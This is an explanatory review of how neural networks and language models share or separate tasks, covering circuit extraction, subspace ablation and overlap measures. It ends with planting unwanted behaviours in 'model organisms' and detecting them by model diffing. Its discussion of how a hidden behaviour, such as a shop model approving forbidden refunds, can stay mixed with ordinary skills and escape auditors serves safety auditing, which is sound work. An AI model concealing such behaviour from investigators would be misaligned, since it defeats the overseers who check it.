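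Splitting the hidden units between the shape and position tasks improved performance only in some cases. When both groups had enough units, the split networks formed more efficient internal representations. *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) reports that the best split gave 14 of the 18 hidden units to shape and 4 to position, because naming the shape is the harder task.

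Splitting the network keeps the two tasks' gradients from conflicting, but any split halves the connections from hidden units to outputs, from 324 (18 × 18) to 162.

Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, used simulated evolution to compare splitting hidden units between tasks with sharing them. Each network in a population of 200 inherited its learning rates and its division of hidden units, and the best learners had the most offspring. When the networks were trained with squared error, which Rueckl and colleagues had used, they evolved to split their hidden units between tasks. When they were trained with cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, they evolved to share all of them, and these networks learned better than the split ones.

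Squared error and cross-entropy differ in how strongly they correct bad mistakes. For an output unit with an S-shaped activation function, output *y* between 0 and 1, and target *t*, the correction to the unit's input is proportional to (*t* − *y*) · *y*(1 − *y*) under squared error, but to *t* − *y* under cross-entropy. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.01, the corrections are about 0.01 and 0.99. Squared error therefore hardly corrects an output that is confidently wrong, and interference from another task can produce such outputs. Splitting prevents this interference, while cross-entropy makes the resulting errors easy to correct.

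Bullinaria's *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* describes later simulations in which the error measure also evolved. It became almost pure cross-entropy, and unsplit networks did better than split ones at every size from 9 to 1,000 hidden units. But when a network could have only half of the possible connections or fewer, splitting worked better, and the best design shared almost no hidden units between the tasks. Among fully connected networks, the best design was unsplit for one pair of classification tasks and split for another. Bullinaria found it hard to formulate any general rule for when splitting helps.

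Language models also train with cross-entropy, so the old argument that sharing severely impairs learning probably doesn't apply to them. But these simulations mostly compare how networks are wired, which is a poor guide to what their units do. An unsplit network can keep tasks separate by setting some weights near zero or using different directions for different tasks. Conversely, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) finds that splitting a network into modules does not guarantee that the modules specialise. In its simple setting, they could specialise only if the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

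### The seventeenth proposition

In 1990 the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon used a small network to argue that some things a network learns are not stored in a separate part of it. They were challenging the everyday idea of belief, which assumes that someone can lose one belief and keep the others, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no role.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). They then trained a second network on the same 16 plus "fish have eggs". The two networks had different weights, but the researchers could find no unit, connection or group of connections that corresponded to the added proposition. Every weight seemed to help store every proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people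 don't have beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

Put an unwanted behaviour in place of the seventeenth proposition, and the argument implies that there is nothing to cut out.

The comparison is weak evidence because two networks trained on the *same* 16 propositions will also differ in nearly every weight if they start from different random values. Most of the difference may therefore have nothing to do with the extra proposition about fish and eggs. Comparing one network before and after it learns that proposition would be more informative.

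Other replies concern the level of description. Clark argued for looking at patterns of activation, which can fall into meaningful groups even if single weights mean nothing. Smolensky replied that a proposition can correspond to a region in the space of all possible weights. The two-input unit from the forgetting example shows how this could work. If one fact has the input (0.8, 0.6) and another has (0.8, −0.6), moving the weights along (0.6, −0.8) changes the answer on the second fact by 0.96 per unit of movement and leaves the answer on the first unchanged. This happens even though both weights change and neither belongs to the second fact.

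Whether one fact can change without affecting others depends on how the network computes its answers. "Dogs have fur" and "cats have paws" contain the same words as "dogs have paws" and "cats have fur". If a unit adds up a contribution from each word, its outputs for the first two sentences must have the same sum as its outputs for the last two, so no change of weights can alter just one of the four. A network with hidden units can avoid this restriction, but only if it has learned to treat the combinations separately.

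Ramsey, Stich and Garon also wanted a part of the network, not just a direction in its weights, that is active when a belief guides behaviour and idle otherwise. They reasoned that if units and connections store many representations at once, using one must mean using them all. Forster and Saidel gave a concrete network as a counterexample in 1994. The sparse features in the toy models of superposition are another counterexample, since a layer can store a feature that contributes nothing to its current activations.

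So the argument fails as a general proof, but it shows that looking at weights one by one can miss something the network has certainly learned. The replies are also limited, because calculating the direction (0.6, −0.8) requires already knowing the inputs for both facts.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues studied the question in a network that learned many more tasks, 20 in all, of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. The network had 256 recurrent units, which feed back into one another at every time step, so it could hold information after the input had gone. One task, Anti, was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. Others were to report the stronger of two stimuli or to remember a direction during a delay. An extra input, called the rule, indicated which task to perform.

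For each unit and task, they measured the variance *V* of the unit's activity across different stimuli. To compare tasks A and B, they calculated

(*V*_A − *V*_B) / (*V*_A + *V*_B),

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in B and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A unit with variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8.

The units fell into about 15 clusters, which mostly matched processes shared by several tasks rather than single tasks. For example, two of the tasks presented two streams of stimuli and required the network to ignore one. Three groups of units handled these two tasks. Switching off the first group stopped the network from performing the task based on the first stream but left the other tasks intact. Switching off the second group did the same for the second stream. Switching off the third group impaired every decision task, because they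 all relied on it to compare stimuli. So even the most orderly network had both isolated and shared parts.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh that removes negative values, had two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return.

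When the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protected weights important to earlier tasks, far more units served both of the two-stream tasks than when the networks learned all the tasks together. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks showed the same mixed pattern. This is a reason to expect a behaviour that a model learns late, such as during fine-tuning, to be more mixed with older ones than if the model had learned them all together, though that extrapolates from a single pair of tasks.

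### Motifs that several tasks reuse

Clusters show which units matter for a task but not what those units compute. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines the computation by looking for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the network's activity settles at one place on the ring and remains there after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a structure, such as this ring, that carries out a particular computation.

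To test whether two tasks use the same motif, researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task's setting to the other's and tracked the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly, the tasks shared them. A sudden jump suggested different motifs, although the points might have moved smoothly if the input had taken a different path between the two settings.

In one pair of tasks, the network had to remember a stimulus, then respond in its direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. Both tasks could use the same ring for memory because the network computed the required response before storing it. In a network trained on 15 tasks, other tasks that required remembering a direction also shared a ring, and tasks that required only a category shared a pair of fixed points. A few tasks had a motif that no other task used.

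Tasks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain this kind of sharing. The researchers had expected the sharing to disappear when the network had plenty of units.

They also found clusters in tanh networks, but not aligned with single units. They argue that computations which might interfere need perpendicular patterns of activity. If activations can't be negative, perpendicular patterns must use separate units, because if any unit were active in both, the products of their activations would add up to more than zero. With tanh activations, which can be negative, two patterns can be perpendicular while using the same units, as in the rotated version of the online shop's network. This explains the difference between softplus and tanh, but not why most networks with the non-negative version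 of tanh also formed only two clusters in the 2019 experiment.

#### Adding a task without adding a computation

Driscoll and colleagues then ran a test close to the one that Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument requires. They trained a network on every task except one, which was to remember a stimulus and respond in the opposite direction. They then froze the network and trained only the weights from a new rule input. A network of 256 units has 256 such weights, compared with 65,536 between its recurrent units.

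The network learned the missing task. It learned about as quickly when it had trained earlier on just two tasks, one requiring opposite responses and one requiring memory. Learning was much slower and less reliable when the earlier tasks had not included opposite responses.

In this case the added task has its own 256 weights, in a known place, and deleting them would remove the task without affecting the others. But these weights only select and arrange existing computations. Someone who searched for the task by disabling groups of recurrent units would find only groups that other tasks also need. An unwanted behaviour might likewise consist of ordinary skills and a small switch. The switch would be harder to find in a language model, which has no separate input for the rule and must infer the task from the same text as everything else.

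Tasks seem to share capacity where their computations coincide, and other networks fit this pattern. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examines 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping sets of directions. The fifth presented the options one after another, so it needed memory, and its directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the other four.

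Common measures of similarity can miss such sharing. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, gave networks different amounts of practice on the components of a compound task. The more components a network had practised, the more closely it should have resembled a network trained on the whole task. A measure based on how activity changes from moment to moment showed this order, but two popular measures, which compare the shapes traced by the activations, didn't. Low similarity on the popular measures is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use different computations.

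### Searching for subspaces

If tanh networks have clusters that don't line up with units, looking along other directions should reveal them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) devised a way to do this by searching for two subspaces, one for each task. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their mixtures, like a flat sheet within a room.

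The search re-expresses the network's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates. It assigns one block of coordinates to task A, another to task B and the remainder to neither. Training adjusts the conversion until a simple readout can produce the right answers for A from A's block alone, and likewise for B. Saha and colleagues allow three kinds of conversion:

- **Reordering** only sorts the units into blocks, so it succeeds if the tasks use different units.
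- **Rotation** lets each new coordinate be a mix of units, but keeps all the coordinates perpendicular.
- **A general linear map** also drops the requirement that they be perpendicular, within a limit on how much it may stretch the space.

The researchers test the blocks by ablation. At every time step, they convert the activations, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue. They look for a double dissociation, in which removing A's block damages task A and spares B, while removing B's block does the reverse. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. If the intended drops are 0.7 and 0.6 and the unintended drops are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

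The online shop's network, with its urgency and refund tasks, illustrates what each kind of search can find. The table applies the same formula to the loss of each task's signal.

| Arrangement | Reordering | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| Superposed | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |

In the superposed network, rotation can pick out the two directions at 45 degrees to the units. Erasing one of them removes 98 per cent of one task's signal and 2 per cent of the other's. The general map separates the tasks even better, because it represents the activations as an amount of deadline plus an amount of anger, and either amount can be set to zero.

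Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 of the cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate Anti from the task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network 74 per cent of units strongly favoured one of these tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. These are the scores:

| Search | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
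| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random responses would be right a fifth of the time. Reducing a task to random responses therefore gives a score of at most 0.8, so 0.73 is close to complete separation. In the tanh network, a more thorough search over ways to sort the units reached only 0.08. The score of 0.47 shows a real but far from complete separation, which switching off units could not have revealed.

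#### Could the search invent the separation?

A flexible enough search might produce a separation that has nothing to do with how the network works. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways, including by trying pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, these pairs scored about 0.05 in the softplus network and almost zero in the tanh network.

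They also studied ten tanh networks that had to judge either motion or colour, depending on the context. Reordering and rotation both failed, but a general linear map scored about 0.28. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, so the separation depends on something in the network. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion from about 87 per cent to roughly chance, but reduced accuracy on colour by less than 4 per cent.

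The same networks show that probes can mislead. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and it accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Erasing it changed accuracy by less than half a per cent, so the network evidently used other directions too.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one image model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. With reordering alone, the ratio was 1.1. But they didn't test what the model could still do after either subspace was removed, which they name as a next step. Their results therefore show that the information is separable, but not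 that the model's computations are.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

When one patient can read but can't recognise faces, and another has the opposite problem, neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. They have long used such cases to infer that the brain has separate modules for the two abilities. Plaut tested this inference in 1995 on a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings.

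The network used the same parts for concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth": connections leading from a word's letters towards its meaning, and clean-up units that corrected a roughly right meaning. Damage to the connections impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Concrete words have more features of meaning, which support one another, so the network came to rely more on the clean-up units for them. Abstract words have fewer features, so they depended more on the connections getting the meaning right to begin with.

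Plaut's network was specialised, but not in the way the double dissociation suggested. The same could happen in the shop. Suppose damage to one part stops the forbidden refunds but spares urgency marking, while damage to another part does the reverse. The first part might track long complaints, or anything else that refunds depend on more than urgency marking does. Removing it would then harm other tasks that nobody had compared. Saha and colleagues' score has the same weakness, since it measures damage to only two of the network's 11 tasks.

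Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, so a researcher who picks individual cases may find a double dissociation that is partly due to chance. The same risk applies to any search over many possible ablations, which is why the random maps and shuffled answers are important.

Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, defends a limited version of the inference. In a weak double dissociation, both kinds of damage harm both tasks, but to different degrees. This can happen in a fully distributed system, as it does in the shop's rotated network, which scores 0.28 although each unit serves both tasks. A strong double dissociation, in which the spared task stays close to normal, seems to require some form of modularity, though the modules need not be built in or sealed off from each other. Bullinaria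 counts Plaut's result as compatible with this, because the damage was to different parts of the network. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a "module". Either way, a strong double dissociation shows that damage can impair either task while largely sparing the other, but it doesn't show what the damaged parts compute.

### Separable for someone who knows the tasks

Saha and colleagues' result suggests that it may be possible to remove one task from a network and keep another, even when every unit serves several tasks. This is encouraging for removing a known behaviour that doesn't share its main computation with useful tasks. If the behaviour does share that computation, the near-zero scores for related tasks suggest that removal would fail.

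But the search starts with a lot of information: the network's activations during task A and task B, and the correct answers for both. For the cognitive tasks, it also starts with a ranking of the units by how much their activity varies in each task. The result therefore shows that a separation exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found it without knowing what to separate.

In the control with shuffled answers, the search used the wrong labels and found almost nothing, even in networks that did contain a separation. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a network has no hidden behaviour, because the investigator may have described the behaviour wrongly.

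If the shop suspects that its network approves forbidden refunds, it can collect letters where this happened, label them and look for a subspace to erase. If nobody has noticed the refunds, the shop can still run the search on urgency and another known task, but whatever drives the refunds will end up in one of those two blocks or in the remainder, with no label to distinguish it from everything else the network does.

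## How much language-model circuits overlap across tasks

Researchers usually extract a circuit for each of a few tasks and compare the circuits. A language model has too many parts and performs too many tasks for them to switch off each part in turn and test every task.

### Extracting a circuit

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and one MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and blocks read from a running sum of activations and add their outputs to it, so each can influence any later head or block. Researchers treat the heads and blocks as the nodes of a graph and the influences between them as edges. The graph for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 32,491 edges.

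Researchers extract a circuit using pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". In *activation patching*, they run the model on the first (clean) input but replace one part's activation with its activation on the second (corrupted) input. If the model's preference for "are" falls, that part carries information needed for the task. *Path patching* isolates the direct effect of one part on another by holding the parts in between at their original activations.

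Patching takes a separate run of the model for every part. Edge attribution patching needs much less compute because it estimates all the effects at once, multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient. However, it fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose an output equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so edge attribution patching estimates no effect.

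Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem with EAP-IG, a method that averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. If five blends give activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, close to the true effect of 1. The circuit then consists of the highest-scoring nodes or edges, for example the top 5 per cent.

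### Four tests of a circuit

A circuit is *necessary* if removing it lowers the model's accuracy more than removing similar parts at random. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) take the accuracy without a random set of parts, subtract the accuracy without the circuit, and divide by the normal accuracy. If a model normally scores 90 per cent, but 80 without the random set and 20 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 20)/90 = 0.67.

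A circuit is *sufficient* if it can do the task without the rest of the model. To test this, researchers run the model on a clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. The resulting score, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted input. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) note in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that damage from removal may only show that the intervention disrupted the model, which is a reason not to rely on removal alone.

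Li and Subramani add two more tests. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts matter for different examples of a task. To test this, they extract a circuit for every example, define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits, and measure how much of an example's circuit the task's circuit covers on average. A circuit is *specific* if removing it reduces accuracy on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. If accuracy falls by 60 points when the task's own circuit is removed and by an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is removed, the specificity gap is 2 points.

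### Names and colours in GPT-2

The best-known case of reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One begins with a sentence about Matthew and Robert, and the model must complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, the prompt describes three coloured objects and the model must name the colour of one.

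In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer the later mover heads away from that name, so they copy the other name. In the colour task, the repeated word is the object being asked about, and other heads use it to steer the mover heads towards the right colour. Among the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78 per cent) were common to both. Merullo and colleagues interpret this overlap as reuse of one general procedure for choosing among alternatives in the text.

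The researchers had other reasons for their conclusion besides the count of shared parts. A circuit for completing a range of years shared only 17 per cent of its parts with the name task and 22 per cent with the colour task, and a circuit for recalling capital cities shared 25 per cent with both. The model got the colour task right only 49.6 per cent of the time, and its inhibition heads were active during the task but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. With both changes, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

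The rise itself is not very surprising, because the researchers had in effect supplied the information about which answers were wrong. The better evidence is that the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

The 78 per cent overlap covers only attention heads, and it may not hold in other models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, none of the top ten were shared, although several of the name task's heads performed the same kind of function in both tasks. Two tasks can therefore use the same procedure with different heads.

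### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani tested whether this kind of overlap is informative about a particular task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, logical expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradient passes back through the layers. They built the circuits once from heads and MLP blocks, and once from the individual neurons inside the blocks.

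| Parts | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and blocks recur across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to their task, though hardly any of the same neurons recur across examples. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

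A circuit that is specific to one task can still affect others. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, removing another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31 per cent.

Results on the name task may explain why so little recurs at the finer scale. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 autoencoder features that appeared in at least half the examples, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Removing each example's most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

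#### Overlap that the method guarantees

Some of the consistency comes from the choice of parts. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG keeps the top 24 parts for each example, and for addition nearly all of these are MLP blocks. If all 24 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either, which would then be at least 22/26, or about 0.85. Removing almost every MLP block would probably also ruin performance on any task, which would make the specificity gap close to zero.

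This can't be the whole explanation, because circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contain many more heads, yet their average gaps are still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also removed only the parts that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Removing these parts from the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other tasks' circuits, removing such parts reduced accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, or more.

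The choice of method also strongly affects which parts are included in a circuit. Circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Two random selections of 10 per cent of the parts would have an overlap of about 0.05, so both figures are above chance. But the 0.56 must partly reflect which parts EAP-IG tends to select.

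Even one method can find very different circuits for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of an EAP-IG variant reduced the overlap with the task's typical circuit to 0.086. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits on a new sample of the same data.

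### Shared by one test, separate by another

Other studies report that circuits for different tasks are largely separate. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits of edges for ten tasks in five models. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words had similar circuits, while calculating an expression and spelling it out had different ones. Arithmetic and grammar circuits mostly failed at each other's tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also found little overlap between circuits for language itself and circuits for tasks that use language. Running one task on another's circuit gave a median faithfulness of only 0.11 to 0.14 when both tasks were of the same kind, and 0.01 to 0.05 when they were of different kinds.

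These results and Li and Subramani's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose the shop now uses a language model. Marking urgent letters needs block M and head U, while approving forbidden refunds needs block M and head R. The circuits share one of these three parts. Removing the refund circuit removes M, which stops urgency marking completely, so the specificity gap is zero and the tasks seem to share everything. But urgency marking can't run on the refund circuit alone, which lacks U, so its faithfulness there is zero and the tasks seem to share nothing. Removing only R would stop the refund approvals but leave urgency marking intact, showing that the circuits overlap only in part.

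Counting edges instead of nodes widens the disagreement, because two tasks can use the same block through different connections. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap does not necessarily mean the tasks are independent, since a few shared edges may matter a great deal.

The overlap figure also doesn't show whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between a circuit for naming a capital's country and a circuit for naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to contain what the other task needed.

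### Several circuits for one task

Comparing circuits across tasks assumes that each task has one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject. They extracted a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants, comparing 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

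Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then must say what a certain box contains. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box.

The figure of 43 depends on how failure was defined and on the mix of tasks. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own by more than the estimated noise, so some failures may be small. The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, while all nine pairs from a task of continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways. Overlap hardly predicted whether circuits transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

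*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. It divides a task's inputs into bands and extracts a circuit from each. The circuits worked no better on their own band than on the others. In the four larger models tested, small circuits from a slower extraction method retained 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained 2 to 15 per cent. A circuit may therefore fail on a new variant of a task because the extraction method missed part of the mechanism.

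Extraction can also merge two mechanisms without any sign of it. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from an even mixture of addition and the box task. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuit for each task, although neither separate circuit worked on the other task. The two separate circuits shared 28 per cent of its edges, while another 15 per cent appeared only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. If the shop's examples of ordinary replies included many forbidden refunds, a circuit extracted from them could contain the mechanisms for both kinds of reply and still pass the usual test.

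### Evidence of real reuse

The stronger cases for reuse identify what the shared parts do. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word. At the word after the number, they patched in activations from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence. This made the model ready to end its sentence early, but only if they patched at layer 18 or earlier. Three attention heads in that layer read the target length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end.

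The model also infers unstated lengths. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts a third of the same length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. The activations that the countdown heads read represent stated and inferred lengths in similar ways. They also have the same geometry that earlier work found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it predicts line breaks.

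The evidence is weaker for the longer list of uses, which includes haikus, tweets and tables. The researchers found these uses by searching for text that strongly activated a probe built from the outputs of layer 18. This shows that the signal is present in such text, but not that the model depends on it.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task. For a prompt that asks for an antonym, such a head produces words like "opposite". On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it. The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words fitted the task in a tenth of the prompts.

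Their patching experiment is more convincing. The researchers took the heads' average activations from either style of prompt and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which the model had been answering incorrectly. Activations from both styles made the model name the capital more often, but activations of the same heads from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. One head produces words for "cities" in the capitals task and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker, so two tasks can use the same head for different computations.

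A model can also reuse the same heads for artificial prompts and ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen found eight heads that influenced how a small model answered yes-or-no prompts containing long runs of letters. They then tested the model on judging which of two claims more reports supported. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for removing random heads from the same layers. However, both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so some of the heads may deal with the form of the answer instead of the evidence.

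### What an overlap figure can mean

The circuits for two tasks may overlap because the tasks use a common algorithm, or because every task needs the same general components, such as blocks that compute each word's meaning. The tasks may also run different computations inside the same parts, either in superposition or in separate neurons of one block. Or the method used to find the circuits may have selected parts that at least one of the tasks doesn't need.

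Three controls would distinguish between these explanations. In the table, a task "suffers" if removing the tested parts lowers its accuracy more than removing random parts of the same number and kind.

| Reason for the overlap | Both tasks suffer without the shared parts | Unrelated tasks suffer too | Task B survives if only task A's directions or neurons go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common algorithm | Yes | No | No |
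| General machinery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different computations in the same parts | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Artefact | No | No | Yes |

Removing the shared parts tests whether the overlap is an artefact, although backup parts could take over and hide a real effect. Testing whether unrelated tasks also use the shared parts distinguishes general machinery from an algorithm common to the two tasks. To distinguish either of these from different computations in the same parts, a researcher can erase only the directions or neurons that task A uses and then test task B, much as Saha and colleagues did with subspaces in small networks.

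Two tasks could use the same feature in different ways, so showing that they share an algorithm requires one more check. If they do share one, changing its input should change both answers in the way expected from that algorithm. The changes in the mover heads and in the predicted string lengths are evidence of this kind.

By these standards, GPT-2 Medium probably uses a common procedure for names and colours. General machinery better explains the large overlaps in Li and Subramani's study, since addition and science questions have little else in common. Their neuron results suggest that the shared blocks also contain different computations, but we can't tell from the published overlaps how much each contributes. If an unwanted behaviour in these models followed the same pattern, removing its circuit of heads and blocks would damage unrelated tasks about as much as the behaviour itself. Removing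 only its recurring neurons would do less damage to other tasks, but the behaviour might still occur on many inputs.

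## Finding a behaviour trained alongside others

Researchers can extract a circuit only for a behaviour they can name, and an auditor often can't name the unwanted behaviour. To study this harder case, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have an investigator look for it without knowing what it is. They call the model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists experiment on.

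Deliberately planting an unwanted behaviour in a model allows a controlled test of whether training on other tasks hides it. The shop could train one copy of its model only on letters with forbidden refunds, and another on the same letters mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. If both copies approve forbidden refunds equally often but an investigator finds the behaviour only in the first, training on the ordinary letters made it harder to find.

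### Subtracting one model from another

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. The investigator can then use model diffing, which is comparing a model with an earlier version of itself to infer what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a cheap way to do this:

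1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of random web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages.
3. Translate each average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that repeats a series of words, so that the model's next word names whatever the inserted activations represent.
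4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. This is called steering, and it pushes the answers towards the training material.

The method works mainly because of the averaging in step 2. If the differences peculiar to each passage are independent, averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks them by a factor of about 100, while anything that fine-tuning added to every passage keeps its full size.

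The results can clearly show the effect of training. One model was trained on false facts about cake baking. When the researchers added the difference, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake-baking method. Another model was trained only on number sequences that induce a liking for cats, and its difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

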